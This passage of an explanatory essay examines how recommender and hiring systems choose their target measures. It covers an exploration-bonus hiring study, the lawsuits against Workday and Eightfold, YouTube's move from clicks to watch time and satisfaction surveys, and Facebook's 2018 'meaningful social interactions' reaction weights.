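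The researchers set *α* at 1.96, a standard choice in statistics, which makes the score roughly the top of the range in which the applicant's true chance is likely to fall. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 0.12 and a bonus of 0.02, while another has 0.10 and 0.04. An ordinary model ranks the first applicant higher, but with the bonus, the first scores 0.12 + 1.96 × 0.02 = 0.159 and the second 0.10 + 1.96 × 0.04 = 0.178, so the second gets the interview. The result then goes into the training data, and the next applicant with a similar background gets a smaller bonus. If people like the second applicant turn out to do badly, their predicted chance will fall too, and the model will stop selecting them.

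Li and colleagues trained an ordinary model and an exploring one on applications from 2016 and 2017. They ran both models on almost 40,000 applications from January 2018 to April 2019, updating the models after every 100 applicants. Each model had to select as many people as the recruiters had. Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of the applicants.

| | Recruiters | Ordinary model | Exploring model |
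|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share of those selected whom the company would hire | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |

On these figures, both models were much better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire. But the ordinary model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic people selected, while the exploring model more than doubled it, although nobody had instructed it to increase diversity.

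### How far to trust the result

The shares of each group can be counted directly, because the company recorded the race and sex of everyone who applied. The hiring rates are harder to establish, because the study used old records and many of the people the models selected were never interviewed.

To estimate how applicants who weren't interviewed would have done, the researchers used the results of similar applicants who were, and gave more weight to the kinds of people each model preferred. This works only if recruiters didn't base their choices on information missing from the data. That is fairly plausible here, because recruiters never met the applicants and the company's software had already reduced most applications to a fixed set of fields.

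The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters let through far more people than others, so the researchers could also test whether recruiters had a good eye for talent. If they did, the strict ones should have picked better candidates than the lenient ones, but their picks were no better.

The same random assignment also let the researchers compare applicants who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter. Among these borderline cases, the company hired about 8.5% of those with high scores from the exploring model and 6.3% of those with low scores. Li and colleagues take this as support for following the model in close calls, but the gap of 2.2 percentage points is weak evidence because the standard errors, which measure how far chance could move each figure, are 2.6 and 1.2 points. The comparison among all interviewees is more convincing. When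 the researchers picked the top half by each method, the company had hired about 17% of those chosen only by the exploring model and 6% of those chosen only by the simulated recruiter.

The study gives less support to the idea that models learn enough from exploring to justify it. The researchers found no evidence that either model learned during the 16 months, and used simulations to show what learning might look like. One reason is that they could update the models only with applicants whom the recruiters had also interviewed. If the exploring model chose 50 theatre graduates and the recruiters had interviewed five of them, it learned from those five, whereas a live trial would give it results for all 50. Until someone runs such a trial, the study is good evidence that an uncertainty bonus changes who gets an interview with little loss in hiring rates, but much weaker evidence that it finds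 better people over time.

Part of the effect also depended on giving the model each applicant's race, ethnicity and sex, which can create legal problems. Without these details, the Black and Hispanic share fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, and the Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Removing a trait that most applicants shared made the less common parts of their education and work history stand out more. Adding a quota to the ordinary model to match the mix of applicants lowered the estimated hiring rate to about 10%, no better than the recruiters'.

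Little is known about whether the people selected would have been good employees. Among the few hires with records, those the simulated recruiter scored higher were less likely to get a top performance rating. Those the models scored higher tended to get better ratings or promotions, though the link was often too weak to rule out chance. These comparisons covered 180 people with ratings and 233 with promotion records, all of whom had already passed the company's interviews.

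### The case for automated screening

Companies that sell hiring software argue that hiring without it is worse. Kevin Parker, then chief executive of HireVue, which analysed video interviews, told Reuters in 2018 that automation helped employers look beyond the Ivy League and other places where they had always recruited. Software can also apply the same criteria to every applicant, and it doesn't get tired.

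Unaided recruiters do seem easy to outperform. Li and colleagues cite Lerner, who found that recruiters for software engineering jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé, and that their rankings were only weakly related to who eventually got hired. They also cite Hoffman and colleagues, who found that companies got worse results when managers overruled a hiring algorithm's suggestions. In Li and colleagues' own data, recruiters' preferences among interviewees had almost no relation, and if anything a slightly negative one, to whom the company hired.

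This is a reasonable argument for structure, meaning the same questions and criteria for everyone, but a weaker one for any particular product. The ordinary model in *Hiring as Exploration* beat the recruiters on hiring rates but cut the number of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half. A vendor could truthfully advertise the first result without mentioning the second.

A field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel, *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), offers more direct evidence on one kind of structured screening. Working with a recruitment firm, they randomly assigned applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter, to be interviewed by an AI voice agent, or to choose between the two. Human recruiters assessed the interviews and made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were more likely to be offered a job, to start work and to still be there a month later, although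 professional recruiters had predicted otherwise. Most applicants given the choice picked the AI.

The AI interviews also drew out more information relevant to the hiring decision, which may explain the result. The software gathered the evidence and people judged it, so we can learn little from the experiment about software that ranks applicants by itself. The retention figure covers everyone who applied, so it would rise simply because more people were hired, and it doesn't measure how well they worked.

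### When a language model reads the résumé

Older screening systems at least had a target variable that somebody could inspect. An employer can now give a language model a job advertisement and résumés and ask for the strongest applicants without defining "strongest". The model still ranks applicants by some standard, but that standard comes from its training and the wording of the request, and the employer may not know what it is.

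Who or what wrote a résumé can affect its ranking. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang had language models compare versions of the same résumé. The models tended to prefer versions they had written themselves over versions by people, and often over versions by other models, even when the researchers controlled for writing quality. In simulated hiring, applicants who used the same model as the employer were more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who had written their own résumés. The disadvantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

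This is a failure of discriminant validity, since the score tracks something other than the applicant's suitability. An employer would also find it hard to notice, because the favoured applicants may be well qualified. Simple changes aimed at the model's ability to recognise its own writing reduced the effect considerably. But the experiment used simulated hiring, so it can't show how many real applicants have lost an interview this way.

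### Workday and Eightfold in court

Under American law, an employer can be liable for *disparate impact* if a hiring practice falls more heavily on a protected group, even if nobody meant to discriminate. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the applicant can reply that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Barocas and Selbst pointed out that the choice of target variable therefore matters legally. The defence fails if the trait an employer looks for has too little to do with the job, however accurately the software predicts it. A challenge becomes much harder when the trait is relevant and the predictions are good.

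The main legal test so far is *Mobley v. Workday*. In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man in his forties, sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. He alleges that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

In May 2025 a federal court in California let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 or over across the country. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted that Mobley only had to meet a "low bar" at this stage, by adequately alleging that a single policy affected them all. He pointed to Workday's use of AI recommendations to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Wiggins Childs' *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026), a law firm's announcement,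 gave 7 March 2026 as the deadline to join.

Workday also argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact. HR Dive reported that two federal appeals courts elsewhere had taken that view, while a California district court had taken the opposite one in 2017. The judge declined to dismiss the age claims in an order of 6 March 2026. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing summed up the order as "not much, carry on", though some of the coverage treated it as a major ruling. As Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, a judge deciding a motion to dismiss considers whether there would be a valid claim if everything in the complaint were true.

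The most recent ruling concerned California's discrimination law, which Workday argued didn't cover people outside the state who were applying for jobs elsewhere. According to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026), Judge Rita Lin allowed the claims to continue because the alleged discrimination could have taken place at Workday's California headquarters. None of these rulings establishes whether the software discriminated against anyone or what it predicts.

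Two job applicants sued Eightfold, another seller of hiring software, in California in 2026. They allege that it gathers information about applicants and scores how likely they are to succeed in a job, without letting them see the results or correct mistakes. They argue that the results are covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gives people the right to see and correct reports that a company compiles on them for an employer. Eightfold has replied that it doesn't scrape social media, and that it uses information applicants choose to share or its customers provide. If a court accepts the applicants' reading of the law, rejected applicants could find out what a system had recorded about them and challenge it without first proving discrimination.

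## Videos the user wants to see: YouTube's clicks, watch time and surveys

YouTube can tell within seconds whether a viewer clicked on a recommendation, and it says its system learns from over 80 billion such signals a day. The difficulty is deciding which signals show that a viewer found a video worth watching. YouTube began with clicks, moved to watch time in 2012, and later added viewer surveys. The choice of signals affects a lot of viewing, because recommendations account for more of it than subscriptions or search do.

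### Four clicks to find a boxing match

In 2011 YouTube launched a machine-learning system that chose recommendations to maximise video views, and views went up a lot. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering director who joined that year, later told Shubhi Tandon of *Businessworld* that his team had looked at whole visits to the site and found one viewer who searched for a boxing match and clicked on a video whose thumbnail seemed to show the fight. The video was actually of someone talking about the fight, and the viewer clicked on four videos before reaching the match.

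The system counted this as a better visit than one in which the first click led straight to the match, because it produced five views instead of one. The system promoted whatever attracted clicks, including videos with misleading thumbnails. Goodrow said the system had ended up putting obstacles between viewers and what they were looking for. He compared machine learning to a rocket booster, which takes a product off course very quickly if the team points it the wrong way.

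Clicks are subject to Goodhart's law. A click is decent evidence of interest until a system starts searching billions of videos for whatever gets the most clicks.

### From clicks to minutes

In March 2012 YouTube switched to recommending videos based on time watched, with clicks still counting but for less. *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, the post announcing the change, compared the old method to recommending a television show because many people had flicked past it while channel surfing. Views fell by almost 20% in a day. Goodrow remembered this as scary because the whole company had been working to raise views.

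A second post, YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), described the target more precisely. The system now favoured videos that increased the total time a viewer would spend on YouTube, including time spent on later videos. The company argued that people who watch more are happier with what they have found. It also pointed out that more viewing meant more revenue for its partners, and that the average household still watched several hours of television a day, which left YouTube plenty of room to grow. The company therefore wanted watch time for its own sake as well as as a proxy for satisfaction, so it had less reason to notice when longer viewing did not mean greater satisfaction.

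Watch time rose immediately, but this is weak evidence that viewers were happier, because the new system was designed to raise watch time. Goodrow also said that most of the videos with misleading titles and thumbnails started to disappear. This is better evidence because it concerns the original complaint, though he gave no figures.

Within months, some creators had shortened their videos so that a larger share of viewers would reach the end, while others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that they had misunderstood the system's goal, which was to lengthen the viewer's whole visit.

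### Teaching a yes-or-no model to count minutes

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes how the system worked a few years later. The model that ranked candidate videos predicted how long a viewer would watch each one, using a modified form of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

Each time YouTube shows a viewer a video, that counts as an impression, and the outcome is whether the viewer clicked. Ordinary logistic regression gives every impression the same weight in training. YouTube's version weights each clicked impression by how long the viewer then watched, and gives each unclicked impression a weight of 1. The blog post *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* notes that many readers have puzzled over why this works.

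Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times, and 50 clicks lead to 200 minutes of viewing in total. The 950 unclicked impressions have a combined weight of 950, and the 50 clicked ones have a combined weight of 200. If the model can't tell these impressions apart, it will settle on the single probability *p* that minimises

−[200 log *p* + 950 log(1 − *p*)]

The minimum is at *p* = 200/1,150, or about 0.17. That number has no useful meaning by itself, but the odds do:

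*p* / (1 − *p*) = 200/950 ≈ 0.21

The true average is 200 minutes over 1,000 impressions, or 0.20 minutes each, so the odds are a close estimate of expected watch time. In general, with *N* impressions, *k* clicks and watch times *T*ᵢ,

odds = Σ*T*ᵢ / (*N* − *k*) = average watch time / (1 − *k*/*N*)

The estimate is too high by a factor of 1/(1 − click rate). If one impression in twenty leads to a click, the estimate is about 5% too high, and the error shrinks as clicks get rarer.

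Invented figures for the boxing example show what the change achieves.

| | Clicks per 1,000 impressions | Minutes watched | True minutes per impression | Learned odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone talking about the fight | 100 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| The fight | 50 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

A model that predicts clicks ranks the commentary first, and one that predicts minutes ranks the fight first by a wide margin. The remaining error slightly favours videos that attract clicks. A video with 300 clicks and 200 minutes from 1,000 impressions would also average 0.20 minutes per impression, but its odds would be 200/700, or 0.29. The error matters little as long as hardly any videos get clicked that often.

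### Minutes people were glad of

In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a later account for the public, Goodrow admits that he has sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. An hour of either adds the same watch time. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and to explain very low or high ratings. Only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". A viewer who watches a 30-minute video and gives it two stars, then watches a 10-minute video and gives it five, adds 40 minutes of watch time but only 10 minutes of valued watchtime.

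The ratings add information that behaviour leaves out. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues at Google (2021) studied more than two million survey responses from a large commercial platform, which they don't name. People tended to get further through items they rated highly, but items they had watched or read to the same point could get very different ratings. When the researchers tried to predict ratings from a single piece of information, the time someone had spent on an item was less useful than knowing which item it was. Later experiments on X also found that behaviour and stated preference can conflict.

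### Predicting the answers nobody gave

Only about 2% of these surveys got a response, and YouTube can't ask about every video without annoying people. So it trains a model on the answers it has to predict what everyone else would have said. It checks the predictions against real answers that it kept out of the training data.

Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues describe one such model, which predicts the chance that a person would give an item four or five stars. Most ratings were high, so a model could do fairly well by predicting that everyone was satisfied with everything. To prevent this, the researchers gave each low rating three or five times the usual weight in training, then adjusted the predictions to match the real proportions of high and low ratings.

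They used the predictions in a recommender based on *reinforcement learning*, a method in which a system learns to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The reward for each recommendation was engagement multiplied by predicted satisfaction. This reduced the time people spent on unsatisfying items but didn't significantly increase the time they spent on satisfying ones. They got better results by giving no reward when the predicted chance of satisfaction was below 0.75.

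Two invented videos show how much this detail matters.

| | Minutes watched | Chance of a high rating | Simple product | With the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 20 | 0.70 | 14 | 0 |
| Video B | 10 | 0.90 | 9 | 9 |

With simple multiplication, the system would learn to prefer A. With the cut-off, it would give no value to 20 minutes that the viewer would probably have rated highly. The researchers chose the cut-off from the spread of survey answers and predictions, but what counts as "satisfaction" depends on that choice.

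The researchers tested the system on live users for over a month against a version that rewarded only engagement. Satisfying engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. Both figures are partly predictions, because a second model estimated satisfaction. The actual survey answers are more convincing. Five-star ratings rose by 0.48%, and one- and two-star ratings fell by 1.89%. Likes also rose by 0.53%, and people dismissed 3.03% fewer recommendations, although the satisfaction model had used neither signal. The effects are small, but the researchers had changed only one of several components that select candidates for ranking.

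### Multiplying the predictions together

YouTube ranks videos on satisfaction as well as watch time. Its system makes many predictions about each video, which Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, divide into engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, such as likes, ratings and dismissals. The system multiplies these predictions together to get a ranking score, using weights that engineers set by hand for the best results on both kinds of measure.

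They don't publish the formula, but one common way to write a weighted product is

score = *s*₁^*w*₁ × *s*₂^*w*₂ × … × *s*ₙ^*w*ₙ

where each *s* is a prediction and each *w* a weight. Suppose a viewer would probably watch Video C for 10 minutes and has a 0.02 chance of liking it, while Video D would get 5 minutes and a 0.06 chance of a like. With both weights at 1, C scores 0.2 and D scores 0.3. If the weight on minutes rises to 2, C scores 2.0 and D scores 1.5, so C goes first. In a product, unlike the weighted sums in social feeds, a prediction near zero can sink a video however well it does otherwise.

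Zhao, Hong and colleagues also had to account for the effect of the system's past rankings on clicks. People often click on a video because it was at the top of the list, so a model that learns from those clicks will keep putting similar videos at the top. The researchers added a small component that learns how much of a click is due to position, so that the main model can learn what the viewer wanted.

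### What "long-term satisfaction" means here

YouTube has since replaced the hand-set formula with a learned one. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a small neural network that computes each video's ranking score from the predictions about that video and details of the video and the viewer. YouTube launched it first on the page where people watch videos, then on the home page and in Shorts, its short-video feed.

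The network treats the viewer as someone reading down a list who may click on each video, skip it or leave. It ranks videos by

[*p*(click) / (*p*(click) + *p*(leave))] × lift

The lift is the future reward if the viewer clicks on this video, minus the future reward if the viewer leaves the list. Leaving has some value because people often come back through another part of the site. Suppose the chance of a click is 0.08, the chance of leaving is 0.02, and the future rewards are 12 after a click and 9 after leaving. The score is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.02) × (12 − 9) = 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. If the designers ignored what happens after people leave, the score would be 0.8 × 12 = 9.6.

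When Wu and colleagues ignored it, the contribution from recommendations on the watch page rose by 0.2%, which a team responsible only for that page might have called an improvement. But the total for YouTube fell by 0.46%.

The paper's subtitle promises "long-term user satisfaction", and what it means by this is quite specific. The system maximises a total of the form

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

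Each *r* is the reward at one step as a person uses the site, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Wu and colleagues define the main reward as "user satisfaction on watches", and say it is similar to the measure that Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues used in their live tests. That measure combines recorded engagement and a model's prediction of how the person would answer a survey about the item. So "long-term satisfaction" is a running total of engagement and predicted survey answers. Nobody asks viewers whether YouTube has been good for them over a month or a year, and the network trains on only the past few days of data.

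On this measure, the first version of the network beat the previous formula by 0.21%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04% to 0.38%. Accounting for people who leave the list added another 0.66%. These results come from live experiments lasting on the order of weeks.

The system also has secondary objectives, which the paper doesn't name, and each must stay above a minimum. Engineers used to balance the objectives with fixed weights, but these worked badly whenever something else changed. After one change to the model's design, a secondary objective moved by 13.15%. When the system adjusted the weights automatically, the same change moved it by only 1.46%.

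### A questionnaire inside the video

In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tried to give survey answers a more direct influence on recommendations. Most of the researchers work at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The question "Are you satisfied with this video?" appears at the bottom of the screen while a video plays, but only after someone has watched for seven seconds or seen half the video. Viewers can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain".

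YouTube shows the survey on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those surveys get a click, which yields less than one answer per 10,000 views. If engineers simply mixed these answers into the training data, the behavioural records would swamp them.

The researchers gave the questionnaire its own small set of parameters within the ranking model. The main part of the model can use what these parameters have learned, but behavioural data can't overwrite them. They then trained the whole model to minimise

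total loss = behaviour loss + *λ*₁ × questionnaire loss + *λ*₂ × alignment loss

The first term of the loss, a measure of error, covers predictions of which videos people will respond to, and the second covers predictions of their survey answers. The third pushes the main ranking to put videos that people called satisfying above those they called dissatisfying. This third term adapts a technique that developers use to train chatbots on human preferences. The model keeps learning as new answers arrive, whereas earlier systems usually trained a separate satisfaction model before adding it to the ranking system.

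The researchers tested it for seven days on 5.1% of traffic, in two parts of the platform.

| Change against the existing system | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Videos viewed | +0.634% | +0.840% |
| Likes | +0.497% | +0.243% |
| Shares | +2.177% | +2.052% |
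| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

Every measure moved in the direction the company wanted. Li, He and colleagues call the gains statistically significant, though they give no margins of error, and see them as a sign of "sustained user value". A seven-day test is too short to show that the value lasts. It also can't show what a company would do if satisfying viewers reduced watch time, because here both increased.

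They checked the questionnaire's validity by comparing answers with behaviour, and found that people liked and watched more of the videos they called satisfying. This is a reasonable test of convergent validity. But the questionnaire is most useful when answers and behaviour differ, and agreement on average doesn't show which to trust in those cases.

### Who answers, and when

The people who answer surveys are not typical users either. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020) found in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* that satisfied users of a large recommender were more likely to respond. A model trained on the raw answers will therefore tend to overestimate user satisfaction.

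They predicted each person's chance of responding and weighted each answer by 1 divided by that chance. Suppose 10,000 regular viewers and 10,000 newcomers each see a survey. Of the regulars, 90% are satisfied and 3% respond, which gives 300 answers, 270 of them positive. Of the newcomers, 50% are satisfied and 1% respond, which gives 100 answers, 50 of them positive. In total, 80% of the answers are positive, but only 70% of the viewers are satisfied. Counting each regular's answer about 33 times and each newcomer's 100 times gives the correct 70%.

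In a live test, this weighting reduced unsatisfying experiences, most of all among people who rarely answered surveys. The researchers capped the weights to keep the results stable, accepting that some bias would remain.

The method also depends on the model having the right information about people. If satisfied newcomers respond more often than dissatisfied newcomers who look the same to the model, the 50% in the example is already wrong and the weights can't correct it. YouTube's check against held-back answers doesn't solve this, because those answers also come from people who chose to respond.

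These surveys can also come too early. Kuaishou's question can appear seven seconds into a video, and the Google surveys ask about something the person watched recently. Li, He and colleagues wanted an immediate reaction, with good reason, since people forget how they felt. But someone may enjoy a cooking video and only discover the following weekend that the recipe doesn't work.

These surveys also ask about one video at a time. Goodrow regretted a whole late night of random videos, though he might have given each of them four stars.

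### Overruling satisfied viewers

Some viewers are satisfied with a video because they don't know it is wrong. Goodrow gives the example of someone who is very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, and says YouTube still doesn't want to recommend them. A better survey wouldn't help, because the viewer's answer is sincere. YouTube has decided that on some subjects other considerations can outweigh clicks, watch time and ratings.

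YouTube began limiting recommendations of racy and violent videos in 2011 and of sensational tabloid content in 2015. In 2019 it extended the limits to what it calls "borderline content", which comes close to breaking its rules without doing so. This includes videos claiming that the Moon landing was fake or that orange juice can cure cancer.

Human evaluators follow published guidelines to assess videos and channels. They judge whether a video is authoritative by considering the speaker's reputation, the expertise the subject requires and whether the video delivers what it promises. They judge whether it is borderline by looking for content that is misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful. Doctors and other experts help with specialist subjects. YouTube trains models to imitate these judgements and runs the models on every video. The system promotes news and information videos with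 high authority scores and demotes borderline videos on any topic.

This adds another proxy, because a speaker's reputation is only a rough guide to whether a claim is true. YouTube acknowledges part of the problem. It says it doesn't simply delete such videos because misinformation changes quickly, often lacks a clear consensus and can depend on a person's background.

YouTube mainly offers its own figures as evidence that the override works. It reports that the 2019 change cut the time Americans spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to by 70%. It says borderline videos reached through recommendations now make up "significantly below 1%" of consumption, and that its goal is to keep them below 0.5% of all views. It also reports that demoting tabloid content raised total watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, which would mean that a system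 designed to increase watch time had been recommending videos that reduced it.

YouTube decides what counts as borderline, builds the software that detects it and measures the result. A conspiracy video that the software misses would presumably count as an ordinary one, so the reported share could fall because YouTube recommends fewer of these videos or because it detects fewer of them. To tell the difference, outside researchers would need to label a random sample of recommended videos themselves.

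## "Meaningful social interactions": Facebook's 2018 change of objective

On 11 January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed, the personalised list of posts shown to each user, would favour posts from friends, family and groups. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote that product teams would stop aiming to help people find relevant content. Their new goal was to help people have "more meaningful social interactions", according to *Facebook to emphasize friends, not news*, a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News. This goal had no obvious unit, unlike the easily counted minutes that YouTube had adopted in place of clicks. Facebook's staff had little more than a month to devise one.

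Zuckerberg said research had found that passively consuming media on Facebook, especially video, was not as good for well-being as interacting with other people. He expected time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall. Later that month, Fortune (2018) reported that changes to the feed had already cut time spent by roughly 5%.

The research, as Zuckerberg summarised it, was about what people do on Facebook. It doesn't follow that the posts with the most comments do people the most good, since some of those comments may be quarrels between strangers.

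Facebook was also responding to a decline in user activity, though it publicised this reason less. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave many internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal* and to Congress. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used them to show that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that people were writing fewer original posts. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. One employee said in a training video that Facebook had an "ethical duty" not to turn people into zombies with too much video, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

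### Thirty points for a comment

The measure, called MSI inside the company, gave points for each interaction between users. Metz's 2021 CNN article *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reports the point values from an internal note of December 2017.

| Interaction | Points, first half of 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
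| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give the same values except for event replies. A comment was "significant" if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Staff could then multiply the total by a number that depended on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

The feed has to rank a post before anyone responds to it. Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed, said Facebook would therefore predict which posts people might want to interact with their friends about, and show those higher. Facebook combined the predictions into a weighted score, as other social feeds do.

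Suppose a photo of a new baby gets 60 likes and two long comments, while a divisive article gets 10 likes, 10 angry reactions and 10 long, hostile comments. If interactions between friends count in full, the photo earns 60 + 2 × 30 = 120 points and the article earns 10 + 10 × 5 + 10 × 30 = 360.

| Who is interacting | Baby photo | Divisive article |
|---|---|---|
| Friends | 120 | 360 |
| Members of the same group | 60 | 180 |
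| Strangers | 36 | 108 |

The multipliers help somewhat, because a baby photo discussed among friends scores higher than an argument among strangers. But the photo scores lower than the same argument in a group, and the formula doesn't account for whether a comment is kind.

Facebook tried to base the weights on evidence by surveying more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, which supported the use of multipliers. Facebook still made a plain reshare worth five likes, even though many respondents put a low value on having their posts reshared because they saw this as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's own friends.

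The note also describes experiments in which Facebook gave some posts slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. Staff used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write after receiving each kind of feedback. These predictions are useful for a company worried about a decline in posting, but the weights seem to have mixed feedback that gets people to post more with feedback they find meaningful, which isn't necessarily the same.

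Jenna Burrell, of the research organisation Data & Society, pointed out to Metz that the note doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. In the social scientists' terms, this is a problem of content validity, because the measure covered who interacted and how, but not what they said. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that the company had done a significant amount of research and run three tests on some users before the launch. She also said the change was less radical than it sounded, because Facebook already used likes, comments and shares in ranking.

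### Publishers and parties learn what pays

The change worked by Facebook's own business measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on the platform declined, but a 2019 research note that Metz saw lists time spent looking at News Feeds among the things that rose.

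When Facebook's data scientists surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt that their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed post entitled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters criticised BuzzFeed or argued about race. Peretti said BuzzFeed's posts on self-care and animals struggled to reach people, and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

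Peretti was not neutral, because BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic and lost 13% of it in the first half of 2018. But Facebook's researchers then checked the pattern themselves. A memo that November reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. This is a correlation, and upsetting news could attract both clicks and angry comments, but it does show that publishers had a reason to provoke people.

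Political parties made similar complaints to Facebook. In April 2019 two company researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that the team blamed the algorithm. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard comparable complaints in Taiwan and India.

These parties had an obvious interest in blaming Facebook for their own behaviour, and the 80% is one team's estimate. Figures from outside the company are also hard to interpret. Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, but the clashes could easily account for much of the rise. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that the change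 had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that the "angry" reaction dominated many publishers' pages.

Ranking could make the feed angrier even if nobody changed what they posted, by promoting the angriest existing posts. Once publishers and political parties noticed, they could post more angry content. This second effect is an example of Goodhart's law. A test that changes the ranking for only a few users before launch is unlikely to detect it, because publishers have little reason to adapt to so small an audience.

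The friends-and-family part of the change seems to have been sound. One internal memo noted that posts from close connections were more trustworthy and that people found them more meaningful. Staff mostly blamed the weight given to reshares, among which they found misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent". One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", promoted a post if people further along a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on it or reshare it. A post could therefore score well because of a long argument among people its author had never met.

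### Five points for anger

The best-known part of the story is how Facebook weighted the angry emoji. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a *Washington Post* article based on the same leaked documents, traces how that weight changed while a like stayed at 1.

| Period | "Angry" | "Love" and "sad" |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 |
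| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes more effort than tapping "like", so it must signal a stronger response, but that response could be unfavourable. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click "angry" on things they disliked, although this would make Facebook show similar posts more often. The meaning of the other emojis also varied by place. An employee noted in 2019 that people in Myanmar took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult.

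Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* fairly objected that the *Post*'s headline made it look as if Facebook had singled out anger for a reward, when all five new emojis got the same weight. "Angry" was also the rarest reaction, with 429 million clicks a week against 11 billion for "love" and 63 billion likes. At equal weights, "love" would have contributed about 26 times as many points as "angry".

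But an overall total can hide a strong effect on particular posts. Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, toxic political posts and posts opposing vaccines. When the company finally set the weight of angry reactions to zero, they found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same. Facebook was adjusting several other weights around the same time, so this change may not account for the whole effect. The result still suggests that Facebook could have made the change years earlier without losing engagement.

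### What staff proposed

Facebook's employees had suggested many fixes by then. In April 2019 one data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. From July that year, staff circulated proposals to cut the value of several emojis. Managers rejected a worldwide version of these cuts at the last minute. One employee later wrote that the company had been cautious because it did not want to distinguish between emotions.

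In spring 2020 Facebook removed downstream MSI for political and health posts, after early tests showed that this reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

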